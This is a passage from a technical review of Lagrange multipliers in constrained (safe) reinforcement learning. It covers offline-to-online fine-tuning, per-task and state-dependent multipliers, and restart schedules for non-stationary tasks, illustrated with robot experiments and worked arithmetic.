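Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed dataset of past experience. The agent never acts during training, so it can't cause collisions, but it also can't test its estimates. If the critic badly overrates an action missing from the data, no new experience corrects the error. Offline methods therefore discourage actions unlike those in the data. When online training begins, the agent collects its own experience, and the objective no longer discourages such actions.

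Moving from offline to online training is a task switch only in a loose sense, because the robot, the reward, the cost and the limit all stay the same. The optimal multiplier λ* can still change. In the first section, λ* was the slope of R(C), the best reward available at each level of cost. This curve is different for offline and online agents because an offline agent has to choose among policies that stay close to the data, while an online agent can choose any policy. The slopes of the two curves can be very different at the same limit.

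Chen and colleagues used ten simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 20 and five random seeds. Some of their data came from a public collection introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), and the rest came from a policy that acted at random. The online algorithm, SAC-lag, combines a learned multiplier with soft actor-critic, a standard method that also rewards varied behaviour.

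### Why the offline multiplier does not transfer

In BallCircle, a ball-shaped robot earns reward for moving around a circle and incurs cost when it leaves a safe zone. An offline method called BEAR-lag finished training on this task with λ near 1,500. The online method SAC-lag needed a λ of only about 0.65.

Chen and colleagues ruled out carrying over the 1,500 because of this gap, and the arithmetic supports this. Their best BallCircle policy earned a reward of 603.9 per episode, so at λ = 1,500 avoiding one unit of cost would count as much as the reward from about two and a half episodes. Dual ascent would be too slow to correct this. With a limit of 20 and their listed step size of 0.0001, λ would fall by at most 0.002 per update, so it would need about 750,000 updates to reach 0.65. Their BallCircle runs had about 200.

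Windup may explain part of the gap. BEAR-lag enforces two limits at once, one on cost and one on distance from the data. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out that these limits can conflict, because a policy that imitates partly unsafe data will be partly unsafe, and they describe the two multipliers as rising alternately. Roy and colleagues had the same problem when they gave a game character a constraint it could not satisfy.

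Offline training also has no measured costs for the current policy, so it updates λ from the cost critic's estimates. A persistent error in the critic therefore keeps pushing λ in the same direction. Liu and colleagues' version of BEAR-lag uses a PID controller with an integral gain of 0.003. With that gain, an estimated excess of 5 per update would raise λ to 1,500 after 100,000 updates, even if the policy were perfectly safe.

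Some offline methods leave no multiplier that the online phase can reuse. Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), from Xu and colleagues, supplied the offline policies for most of the Marvel experiments. It ignores the reward of any action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. CPQ learns a multiplier, but that multiplier controls how strongly training inflates the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, not how heavily cost counts against reward. The designer therefore still has to choose a starting λ for the online phase.

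### Critics left over from the old objective

SAC-lag improves its policy by favouring actions with a high value of:

Q_r − λQ_c

Q_r and Q_c are the critics' estimates of future reward and future cost. λ multiplies any error in Q_c, so an inaccurate cost critic makes the penalty wrong even when λ is correct.

Chen and colleagues checked the critics by letting the offline policy act in the environment and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual rewards and costs. This correlation is 1 if the critic ranks all cases correctly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one, and −1 if its ranking is exactly reversed.

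| Task | Critic | Starts from the dataset, before and after retraining | Random starts, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | Reward | −0.39, then 0.83 | −0.24, then 0.57 |
| BallCircle | Cost | 0.17, then 0.83 | −0.25, then 0.36 |
| CarRun | Reward | −0.51, then 0.83 | −0.11, then −0.01 |
| CarRun | Cost | −0.43, then 0.49 | −0.24, then 0.13 |

Seven of the eight correlations were negative before retraining, so the critics tended to rank cases the wrong way round. CPQ is designed to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, while most of the recorded actions had no cost. An agent that relies on such a critic stays close to the data. In BallCircle, plain fine-tuning kept the cost far below the limit for a long time but hardly improved the reward, and it did worse than training from scratch.

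Xu and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem in preliminary experiments, where updating CPQ's policy with Q_r − λQ_c didn't work well with their distorted cost critic. SAC-lag applies the same kind of update to the same kind of critic as soon as online training begins.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, value pre-alignment, retrains both critics on the old dataset before the agent acts. It leaves the policy unchanged and drops the offline penalties. The cost critic learns to predict:

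c + γ[Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π(a′|s′)]

Here c is the recorded cost, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the offline policy would take there. The logarithm raises the estimate where the policy is uncertain. The reward critic gets the same kind of bonus with twice the weight, which encourages the agent to explore uncertain actions. Those actions may be unsafe, so the correction makes a suitable λ more important.

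### Starting at zero and starting near the answer

Chen and colleagues ran SAC-lag with the retrained critics and plain dual ascent, starting the multiplier either at zero or at a value they had found by trial (0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in CarRun).

Starting from a well-chosen multiplier kept the cost under control in both tasks. When the multiplier started at zero, the agent far exceeded the cost limit and took much longer to get back below it. The two runs had the same offline policy, retrained critics and update rule, so the starting multiplier explains the difference, and the comparison isolates dual lag more cleanly than any of the robot benchmarks.

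The effect of the multiplier's starting value depends on the step size. If these runs used the listed step size of 0.0001, the summation identity gives a net violation of 0.65/0.0001 = 6,500 as the multiplier rises from zero to 0.65. Over 200 updates, that is an average cost of 52.5 against a limit of 20. With SafePO's example step size of 0.035, the net violation would be about 19. A larger step can cause oscillation, as the worked example showed, but 0.0001 is very small and probably made starting from zero look worse than necessary. Repeating the comparison at several step sizes would settle this.

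The value of 0.65 also took effort to find. Chen and colleagues concede that good values are difficult to find by experiment and that no theory predicts them accurately. On a real robot, trying a value that turned out too low would itself break the limit.

*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) states that its multiplier needs no specially designed starting value because it adapts to the constraint. But that multiplier limits the fine-tuning itself, not safety costs, so if it adapts late, learning suffers for a while. The starting value matters more for a safety multiplier, because the robot can break its safety limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

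When Chen and colleagues used well-chosen starting multipliers but skipped retraining the critics, the agent did better than from λ = 0 but still fell well short of the full method. This fits the correlations above. From random starts in BallCircle, the old cost critic's estimates had a correlation of −0.25 with the true costs, so raising λ could even steer the agent towards actions with higher true costs.

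### Gains that adapt to the cost

Chen and colleagues tried to make λ reach the right value sooner, rather than look for a better starting value, with a controller they call adaptive PID. In the revised paper, the controller uses the PID update from Safety Gym with smoothing and a delay, and it multiplies each violation by K_I before adding it to the integral I, as OmniSafe does.

The new part is that the gains change during training. From the mean c̄ and standard deviation σ of recent costs, the algorithm updates:

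K_P ← K_P[1 + 0.05 tanh((c̄ − d)/c̄)]

K_I ← K_I[1 + 0.05(c̄ − d)/c̄]

K_D ← K_D[1 + 0.05σ/c̄]

Each gain must stay between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. If the average cost is 40 and the limit is 20, K_I grows by 2.5% per update and doubles after about 28 updates. K_P changes by less than 5% per update because tanh flattens out for large inputs. The aim is to react strongly while the cost is far above the limit and gently once it gets close. Volatile costs raise K_D, which resists further increases in cost.

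The listed gains are hard to reconcile with the reported speed. K_P starts at 0.0001 and the other gains at 0.00001. If the cost stays 50 above the limit and λ changes once per policy update, dual ascent at 0.0001 reaches 0.65 after 130 updates. The controller above needs at least 120, even with K_P and K_I at their upper bounds from the start, so it could hardly be much faster than dual ascent. The 2024 paper gives a different formula, which adds the whole PID output to the previous λ. This accumulates the violations twice and would bring λ to 0.65 in 42 updates, even if the gains stayed at their starting values. That formula fits the results better, although a positive initial I or several updates of λ per policy update could also explain the speed.

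### What retraining and control each contributed

The full method, Marvel, raised the average reward in BallCircle from 166.0 to 603.9. Its final cost was 19.8, just under the limit, compared with 11.0 for the offline policy. In BallCircle and CarCircle, Marvel found a good policy within 15 policy updates, or about 9,000 time steps. The whole BallCircle run took 120,000 time steps, whereas Liu and colleagues used 1.5 million to train on that task online.

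To see which part of the retraining mattered, Chen and colleagues varied it in BallCircle.

| Critics retrained | Uncertainty bonus | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both | No | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | No | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | No | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both, starting from new networks | Yes | 1.2 | 51.0 |

With only the cost critic corrected, the agent ended with less reward than it had before going online. The last row shows an agent whose offline critics were replaced with new ones trained on the same data. It ended with almost no reward and more than twice the permitted cost.

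They also changed the controller while keeping the retrained critics. Dual ascent took much longer to bring the cost down. A PID controller with fixed gains kept the average cost near the limit, but the cost often swung far above it. Adaptive gains reduced these swings. Without retrained critics, however, the adaptive controller did about as badly as plain fine-tuning.

The adaptive rule also helped when the initial gains were poor. Gains from Liu and colleagues' software worked badly in Marvel's much shorter runs, and letting them adapt improved the reward and steadied the cost. Setting the 0.05 in each formula anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 gave similar results at the end of training, but this is little evidence of how the value affects the first burst of violations, which is over by then.

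Marvel did not eliminate that burst. In BallCircle, the offline policy's cost was comfortably below the limit, but it spiked soon after the switch, and the controller then brought it down. Chen and colleagues attribute the spike to the retrained critics, which steer the agent towards high rewards while λ is still small. Their plots omit step 0, where every method still has the offline policy, so the curves don't show the jump from that policy's cost.

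Faster feedback can shorten such a spike but can't prevent it, because I grows only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Starting I at 0.65 would put the penalty in place before the first update.

Marvel also did better on a plot of the highest reward so far against the total cost so far. This is weak evidence about transient violations, because the total includes permitted cost and the highest reward may come from a policy that exceeded the cost limit.

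### Restraining the agent while λ is still small

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, cite the mismatch of critics and multipliers as a weakness of fine-tuning and avoid it by training a new online policy from scratch. The offline policy stays fixed and guides the new one. The multiplier λ starts at 0.001 and can't exceed 5.

Something else therefore has to limit the cost early in training. During this period, both policies propose an action at many of the steps in an episode, and a separate critic estimates the future cost of each. The algorithm compares these estimates with what remains of the episode's cost limit. It takes the guide's action if the estimated cost is within the remaining limit and isn't much higher than the other action's. If neither action is within the limit, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

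Yu and colleagues tested this on four tasks in which two robotic hands pass or throw an object, with a cost limit of 30 and three random seeds. The agent met the limit earlier with the budget rule than without it. They did not compare starting values of λ, so the result shows only that a second safeguard can help while λ is small.

The guide may also hide part of the lag in λ. λ responds to the cost of whole episodes, including the steps the guide controlled. If the guide's actions are safer, λ can settle below the value the new policy needs on its own, and the shortfall appears when the guide is removed. Yu and colleagues phase the guide out over the first 40,000 of 100,000 iterations, which gives λ time to adjust.

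### What a second switch would do to the gains

Each Marvel run switches once, from offline to online training, and the environment stays the same. The controller's gains start at their initial values, so the experiments don't show what happens when a controller that has already adapted is used on another task.

The formulas suggest a problem after an easy task, because K_I falls much faster than it rises. When the average cost is 2 and the limit is 20, each update multiplies K_I by 0.55, so K_I drops from its initial value to its lower bound in four updates. If a harder task then raises the average cost to 40, K_I needs 94 updates to recover. While K_I is at its lower bound, raising I by the same amount takes ten times as much violation as at its initial value. Dual ascent loses its multiplier during an easy task, but its step size stays the same.

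K_D has the opposite flaw. The ratio σ/c̄ is never negative, so K_D can only grow, and one volatile period can leave it permanently high. Chen and colleagues suggest resetting it when the environment enters a new phase. The same argument applies to K_I and K_P. A designer could reset all three gains at a known task switch and still keep the accumulated I if the new task needs a similar penalty.

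## A separate multiplier for each task or state

Keeping the old multiplier at a task switch helps only if the new task needs a similar penalty. Spoor and colleagues' sweeps over fixed multipliers show how much the right penalty can differ between tasks. For each task, they defined λ* as the multiplier at which the average cost crosses the limit.

With a cost limit of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across the eight tasks. With limits of 10 on the navigation tasks and 400 on the locomotion tasks, it ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. The lowest value, for the one-legged hopper, is an extrapolation because it lies outside the range of multipliers used in training. Still, loosening the hopper's limit from 25 to 400 lowered its λ*, as expected, by a factor of at least ten.

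Task difficulty predicts λ* poorly. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier version with four navigation tasks, λ* rose with difficulty from circling to reaching goals to pressing buttons, but the hardest task, pushing a box, didn't fit the pattern.

Dual ascent ended with the same return and cost as the best fixed multiplier, λ*, on two of those four tasks, circling and goal. It ended with a higher return on the other two, although training on the pushing task had not fully converged. Starting from λ = 0.001, the dual ascent agents first learned to earn reward with almost no penalty, then brought their cost back towards the limit. Agents with a fixed λ* were more cautious and improved more gradually. The higher returns therefore came with early violations. They also suggest that λ* can be too strict for an agent that is still learning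 the task.

Spoor and colleagues compared dual ascent with PI control in longer runs. The table gives the share of time steps on which each agent exceeded the limit after first meeting it.

| Task | Dual ascent | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circling | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Reaching goals | 47.3% | never met the limit |
| Pressing buttons | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Pushing a box | 20.8% | 2.2% |

A policy at the limit can exceed it through noise alone, so these shares are a poor measure of how large the violations were. The controllers were also unevenly matched, since PI control had an integral gain of 0.0001 and dual ascent had a step size of 0.035. By the summation identity, PI control needs a total excess cost of about 10,000 to raise λ by 1, which takes 8 million time steps at an average excess of 25. This probably explains why it failed on the goal task.

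### Saving and restoring λ

If the agent returns to tasks it has trained on before, the simplest remedy is to keep a multiplier for each one:

1. When task k starts, load λₖ, or a default value if the task is new.
2. During the task, train the policy with the penalty λₖ and update λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(J_C − d)) from that task's costs only.
3. When the task ends, save λₖ.

A PID controller also has to save its accumulated error and past costs, and an adaptive optimiser its averages.

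In the worked example, under carry-over, the delivery robot incurs a total violation of 30 every time it switches from task A to task B, provided it has settled in A first. With saved multipliers, this happens only on its first stay in B, because λ starts at 4 on later visits. The robot also no longer stands still for 21 iterations each time it returns to A.

Leaving B early doesn't change the total violation. If the robot leaves after ten iterations, its violations so far add up to 19.5 and λ has reached 2.95. The remaining 10.5 accumulate on the next visit. Over any number of visits, the net violation in B equals the total change in B's multiplier divided by η.

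The method needs a correct task label. If the robot loads A's multiplier while doing B, it incurs the full 30 again. It also overwrites A's saved value of 1 with 4, so it will stand still the next time it does A.

The saved value also has to suit the current version of the task. If the rewards have grown tenfold since the last visit, λₖ is ten times too low. A new cost limit also makes the saved value wrong, as in the hopper example. With reward-scale weighting, the designer has to restore the weighting factor along with λₖ, because the effective penalty is their product.

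Finally, the policy has to match the saved multiplier. If all tasks share one network, training on other tasks may have changed how the agent behaves in this one. In that case, even a correct saved λ cannot prevent the first violations, just as recomputing λ at every update did not prevent CPO's cost spikes on the robotic arm.

A task the agent has never seen has no stored multiplier. On the first visit, the multiplier starts from a default or from the last task's value, with the same violations as any other reset or carry-over.

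### A walking robot with one learner per task

*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used a separate multiplier for each task on a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards and, in a second experiment, also to turn left and right. Every task had the same safety constraint, which limited the torso's tilt to 15 degrees in pitch and 30 degrees in roll. Falls can damage the motors, and each reset after a fall takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole walking attempt.

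At the start of each episode, a scheduler chose the direction that would take the robot back towards the centre of its training area. The robot could therefore switch tasks after every episode, and the next task was always known.

Each task had its own policy, critics, stored experience and multiplier. When the robot went back to walking forwards, that task's learner resumed where it had stopped. This meets the requirement that policy and multiplier match, and should eliminate dual lag when the robot returns to a known task.

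On flat ground, the robot learned both walking directions in about an hour and a half, using roughly 60,000 time steps for each. Two of the three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system without the scheduler had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. Learning all four tasks took 320,000 time steps in total.

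The scheduler probably caused most of the drop in interventions, since it kept the robot inside the training area. Ha and colleagues attribute a large reduction in falls to the safety constraint, but this supports using a multiplier, not using a separate one for each task. To isolate the benefit of separate multipliers, they would have had to compare them with a shared one and record the tilt just after each switch.

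Separate learners also need more data, because each learns its task from scratch. Ha and colleagues tried sharing network weights and data between tasks but saw no clear gain, perhaps because experience of walking one way helps little with walking another.

### Separate multipliers for a shared policy

Separate multipliers can also be used when a single policy handles several tasks at once. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a lower and an upper bound on the return in each task and gives every bound its own multiplier.

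Its example has three mazes, in which an agent crosses bridges with different prices to reach a goal. The rewards increase from the first maze to the third. If the shared policy maximises total reward, the third maze's rewards dominate, and the agent takes the best route for that maze in all three. With minimum returns of 5, 50 and 500, the best shared policy is a compromise route acceptable in every maze.

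Here the multipliers balance conflicting tasks, so the right value for one task depends on which other tasks share the policy. Adding a fourth maze could make all three existing multipliers wrong, even if their own mazes stayed the same.

Many multi-task systems already use per-task multipliers for a different constraint. Soft actor-critic tries to keep the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, above a minimum. It does this with a learned weight called the temperature, α. In the version given in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (2020), α is adjusted to minimise:

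α × (entropy − minimum entropy)

Gradient descent on this expression is a form of dual ascent, since it raises α when entropy is below the minimum and lowers it when entropy is above the minimum. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed learning a separate temperature for each task, because an agent with a single temperature may stop exploring once it has solved the easier tasks. *T3S* (2026) also uses separate temperatures, because tasks can be at different stages of learning.

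A shared cost multiplier can also fail to respond when one task exceeds its limit. Suppose an agent trains equally on two tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, and averages a cost of 5 in the first and 45 in the second. The overall average is 25, so the shared λ does not change, even though the second task exceeds its limit by 20. With separate multipliers, λ would fall for the first task and rise for the second.

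### A network in place of the table

Saved multipliers form a table with one entry per task. A neural network can replace the table by computing λ from the current state s, or from s and a description z of the task. The network can then compute λ for states and tasks that have no entry in the table.

Bohez and colleagues built an early version in 2019. They assumed that similar states need similar multipliers, and had the critic network output λ(s) alongside its estimates of reward and cost. They minimised cost subject to a minimum reward, the reverse of the usual setup, so their λ is the weight on reward.

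In one test of a state-dependent multiplier, λ(s), a simulated Minitaur robot had to walk over rough ground at 0.5 metres per second or faster while using as little motor power as possible. With a single λ, training swung between policies that were too slow and ones that were faster than necessary. With λ(s), the robot stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power. Some of this steadiness comes from a stricter constraint, because λ(s) enforces the minimum speed in every state, while a single λ enforces it only on average.

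Bohez and colleagues then gave the networks a target speed z, drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, and learned λ(s, z). The resulting policy met all six target speeds they tested and exceeded none by more than 0.05 metres per second. No fixed penalty weight did well at every speed. But at a target of 0.5 metres per second, the learned policy's penalty for power use and collisions between its own parts was 361 watts, compared with 143 for policies trained only for that speed. They explain that different speeds require different ways of walking, which their fairly simple network probably could not represent well.

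A network may sometimes be unnecessary. *EigenSafe* (2025) states that its multiplier should in theory depend on both state and action, but uses a single number in practice. That number grew large enough during training to enforce the safety constraints. However, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a uniform penalty tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states while leaving it unsafe in dangerous ones.

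### Why dual ascent on a network oscillates

The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), published in May 2026, addresses the instability of these networks. Let e(s) be the cost the agent can expect from state s onwards, minus the limit. Plain dual ascent adjusts the network's weights w by:

w ← w + α × average of e(s)∇λ(s)

Here α is a step size, and ∇λ(s) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The output lags behind the policy just as a single multiplier does, and using a network adds two more problems.

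A network with one weight shows the first. Let λ(s) = ws, and consider two states, s = 1 and s = 3. The agent exceeds the limit by 1 in state 3 and exactly meets it in state 1. If α = 0.1 and the update uses the sum over both states, w rises by 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. The multiplier therefore rises by 0.9 in state 3, nine times as much as a separate multiplier would with the same step size. It also rises by 0.3 in state 1, where there was no violation. In a large network, the same effect can make an agent needlessly cautious in safe areas next to hazards. The summation identity also no longer holds, because λ in one state now depends on violations in others.

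The second problem is forgetting. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, and training the network on these can erase penalties that are still valid for hazards the agent no longer encounters. A task switch changes the visited states abruptly, so it could erase much of what the network learned in the old task, whereas entries in a table would stay unchanged.

The standard way to get convergence is to separate the time scales, as described in the first section, and update the multiplier network the most slowly. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all the step sizes must also shrink over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

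Shrinking the step size makes a multiplier slower to adapt when the agent switches tasks. Suppose the step size at update k is 1/k, which meets the conditions on the sum, and the task switches at update 10,000. If the agent then exceeds its limit by 1 at every update, λ needs about 17,000 further updates to rise by 1. After a switch at update 100,000, the same rise would take about 170,000 updates. A designer who expects task switches therefore has to keep the step size from shrinking or raise it again after each switch.

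### A quadratic penalty and a regression target

ALaM first adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. With a penalty factor ρ, the policy responds to an effective multiplier of:

max(0, λ(s) + ρe(s))

The second term depends on the current excess, so it reacts before the network has learned anything. At ρ = 5, the largest value the method allows, an excess of 2 immediately adds 10 to the penalty. The term is the proportional term of a PI controller, applied separately in each state.

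ρ is also the step size of the exact update for λ. In the delivery robot's switch from A to B, with a policy that adapts at once and ρ = 5, the first violation is 0.5 and the total is 0.6. Dual ascent at η = 0.1 produced 3 and 30. Raising η to 5 without the quadratic penalty would not achieve the same thing. λ would jump from 1 to 16, fall to 11, 6 and back to 1, and repeat this cycle forever. The quadratic penalty is what makes such a large step usable.

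During training, ρ grows by 1% whenever a measure of overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, and it never shrinks. An agent that switches tasks would keep whatever ρ it had reached, though the cap limits how much harm this can do.

The other change is in how the network learns. For each state in a batch, the algorithm computes the value that exact dual ascent would give:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρe(s))

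It then trains the network to bring its outputs closer to these targets. In the two-state example with ρ = 0.1, the target is 0.1 above the current multiplier in state 3 and equal to it in state 1. The best fit raises the multiplier by 0.09 in state 3, so it no longer overshoots. It also raises the multiplier by 0.03 in state 1, which is a tenth of the earlier spillover.

This advantage appears only after several gradient steps. The first step towards the target has the same direction as the dual ascent update, unless the cut-off at zero applies. Later steps differ because the target is held fixed and the steps shrink as the output approaches it. ALaM takes five small steps every 200 policy updates, so some of its stability may come from changing the multipliers less.

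ALaM also has a convergence proof, but it assumes a convex problem, a network that can represent any multiplier function, and a policy fully optimised before each update, none of which holds exactly in real training.

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds and 4 million time steps per run. All the Lagrangian methods used soft actor-critic, which makes their multipliers easier to compare. A single multiplier and a network trained by plain dual ascent both oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the oscillations but often earned less reward. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost when both were averaged over the last tenth of training. When the experimenters kept the quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with dual ascent, the oscillations increased and performance fell.

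### Predicting a multiplier for a new task

A network that has learned where penalties are needed might supply a starting multiplier for a task it has never seen. The best evidence comes from maps of ALaM's multipliers in a task where a robot drives past obstacles to a goal. As the robot's speed increased, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, where it needed more room to brake, and fell inside them, because it would leave them sooner. The pattern remained sensible at speeds the robot had rarely reached in training. The network trained by plain dual ascent assigned high multipliers almost everywhere at high speed.

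These maps show generalisation to unusual states within one task. This generalisation might extend to a new arrangement of obstacles if the robot's sensors can detect the obstacles. It would not extend to a change in reward, because ALaM's network receives only the state. The delivery robot driving at speed 1 would get the same multiplier in task A and in the more urgent task B, although B needs four times the penalty.

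The network would need a description of the task as an input, as in λ(s, z). If z were the delivery robot's urgency a, a network trained on a = 2, 3 and 4 could learn that λ* = a − 1 and correctly predict λ* = 4 for task B. But real tasks seldom differ by only one known number, and the values Spoor and colleagues found follow no simple pattern.

Bohez and colleagues tested their policy on an unfamiliar task, a target speed of 0.6 metres per second. The policy fell 0.04 metres per second short of the target, and its penalty was more than double its penalty at 0.5. They attribute this to longer strides that made parts of the robot collide. But the multiplier affects the agent only during training, and they tested the policy without training it further. The result therefore shows how the policy generalised, but not whether λ(s, 0.6) would have been a good starting value.

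A direct test would be to train λ(s, z) on several tasks, use it to set the multiplier's starting value in a task that was left out, and measure the violations that follow. Neither Bohez and colleagues' experiments nor the ALaM experiments included this test. The comparison should include a constant starting value as well as a reset. In Spoor and colleagues' eight tasks with a limit of 25, a constant of 2.53, the middle of the range of λ*, would be within 1.8 of λ* in every task, while a starting value of zero could be off by 4.33. The constant would make the agent too cautious in some tasks, and a network would have to improve on that to be worth training.

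Without a reliable prediction, a designer can start with the constraint at nearly full weight. Bohez and colleagues did this with a real robot arm that had to reach for targets while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, almost all the weight was on visibility. Once the arm met that requirement, the weight shifted to about 80% on reaching, and the arm reached its best performance after roughly 2,500 steps. The high initial weight made the arm learn to keep the cube in view before it learned to reach, but could not prevent the arm from losing sight of the cube while it was still untrained.

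## Restarting on a schedule and learning where to start

Saved multipliers preserve what an agent learned in earlier tasks. Theoretical work on changing environments more often makes the agent discard old knowledge at regular intervals, because old data and an old policy can mislead it. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) applies this idea to CMDPs whose rewards, costs and dynamics can all change during learning. Its algorithm regularly restarts the policy and the value estimates, but never the multiplier.

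### What an epoch restarts

Training runs for M episodes of H steps, which the algorithm groups into epochs of L episodes. An epoch works as follows:

1. At the start, the algorithm sets its estimates of future reward and cost, Q_r and Q_c, to zero and makes the policy choose all actions with equal probability.
2. Before each episode, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α(Q_r − λQ_c)), where α is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
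3. After running the policy, it updates λ from the estimated cost.
4. It re-estimates Q_r and Q_c from recent experience. On a separate schedule, every W episodes, it discards all earlier experience.

λ starts at zero in the first episode of training and carries over from each epoch to the next.

Restarting the policy prevents a kind of windup. Because step 2 multiplies probabilities, the policy accumulates every past difference in value between actions. For M = 1,000,000, H = 10 and a total amount of change (defined below) of 1,000, one set of formulas in the paper gives L ≈ 316, α = 0.001 and a multiplier step size η of 0.001. Suppose one action is worth 5 less than another for 10,000 episodes. Without restarts, the logarithm of their probability ratio falls by 50. If a task switch then reverses the difference, the agent needs another 10,000 episodes before it chooses the two equally often,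 whereas a restart makes their probabilities equal immediately.

The schedule requires more than 3,000 restarts, even if the task changes only ten times. Each restart discards a policy that may have been working well, and the agent takes random actions throughout the first episode of every epoch, whatever the value of λ.

Dual lag remains, and discarding old experience can make it worse. To encourage exploration, the algorithm sets its cost estimate to the lowest possible value wherever data are scarce. The estimate is therefore zero just after the algorithm discards its data, and λ falls at the fastest rate that dual ascent allows.

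### A safety margin that bounds the multiplier

Ding and Lavaei offer two ways to keep λ from growing too large. The simpler one assumes Slater's condition with the same margin γ for all tasks, meaning that in every episode some policy π̄ meets the limit d by at least γ, so J_C(π̄) ≤ d − γ. (Earlier sections used γ for the discount factor.)

The margin bounds the optimal multiplier. At λ*, the best policy π* maximises the penalised reward, so π̄ cannot do better:

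J(π*) ≥ J(π̄) − λ*(J_C(π̄) − d) ≥ J(π̄) + λ*γ

The penalty term for π* is missing because either its cost equals the limit or λ* is zero. Rearranging gives:

λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̄))/γ ≤ H/γ

The last step holds because the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, so no two policies can differ by more than H. If lowering the cost by γ never loses more than H in reward, one unit of cost can't be worth more than H/γ in reward. The delivery robot can stand still, which incurs no cost and leaves a margin of 1. In task B it earns a reward of 4.5 at the cost limit and 0 when it stands still, so λ* is at most 4.5, and its actual value is 4.

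The algorithm then caps λ at twice the bound, 2H/γ, which also limits windup. In the earlier example of a repaired fault, a cap of 9 would have shortened the delivery robot's standstill from 491 iterations to 41. But the designer has to know a margin γ that holds in every task. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a margin of 1, the cap would be 2,000, which hardly restrains λ.

### Dual regularisation

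If some task can only just meet its limit, γ is zero and the optimal multiplier may have no upper bound. For this case, Ding and Lavaei add a leak to dual ascent, which they call dual regularisation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − ξλ))

At each update, λ loses a fraction ηξ of its value, so the influence of old violations fades. In the numerical example, ξ is 0.2, and without new violations λ would halve in about 3,500 episodes, or eleven epochs. This decay is a form of forgetting, but it is much slower than the policy's.

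The leak is there mainly for the proof. Errors in the estimated cost affect the policy in proportion to λ, so their effect would grow without limit if λ did. The leak adds a −ξλ² term that outweighs the terms that grow with λ². The proof also requires the designer to know how much the costs and dynamics will vary within each epoch. Ding and Lavaei suggest that a demand forecast could supply this in an energy system. If only the reward changes, as when a robot chases a moving target through a fixed maze, the variation in costs and dynamics is zero.

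A leaky multiplier, like the averaged violations in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' controller, can stay at a positive value only if the constraint remains violated. At steady state, the excess equals ξλ. With ξ = 0.2, the delivery robot in task B would settle at λ = 3.33 and exceed its limit by 0.67 indefinitely. In the theory, ξ shrinks as the planned number of episodes grows, so this excess disappears in very long runs.

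### The budget of change

The designer needs an upper bound on the total change, called the variation budget, but doesn't need to know when the task will switch. This budget adds up the changes in rewards, costs and dynamics from one episode to the next, and separately the changes in the best policy. For S abrupt switches, each of these totals is at most proportional to SH. Each switch can change the action probabilities at any step by at most 2 in total, so ten switches with H = 10 steps per episode contribute at most 200 to the policy part.

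In the algorithm's formulas, the epoch length L is proportional to the budget to the power −2/3, so a budget that allows eight times as much change makes the epochs a quarter as long. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that if the budget grows in proportion to time, the total loss must do so too under any schedule.

However, a variation budget is a poor predictor of dual lag. The delivery robot's best speed is 1 in both task A and task B, so switching between them adds nothing to the policy part of the budget, even though λ* jumps from 1 to 4.

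For large problems with simple function approximation, Ding and Lavaei prove that both the total lost reward and the net violation grow no faster than M^(3/4) times the cube root of the budget, so their averages per episode shrink to zero. In the numerical example, ignoring constants, this bound is uninformative until M exceeds about ten billion episodes, because below that it is larger than the greatest possible total.

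*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) makes the same choice about what to restart. Its algorithm resets visit counts and value estimates at the start of every frame, the paper's term for an epoch, but carries over a virtual queue that serves as the multiplier. The queue changes only once per frame. With a million episodes and a budget of 8, a frame lasts about 1,000 episodes, so if the task switches early in a frame, the multiplier stays the same for most of those episodes.

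They also offer a version for designers who don't know the budget. It divides training into longer blocks, tries a different guess at the budget in each, and favours guesses that did well before. Each block starts a new copy of the algorithm, which resets the queue to zero. Across a million episodes, this resets the multiplier more than 460 times, whether or not the task has changed. As in the delivery robot example, such a reset can cause a burst of violations on its own.

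### How bursts cancel in the long run

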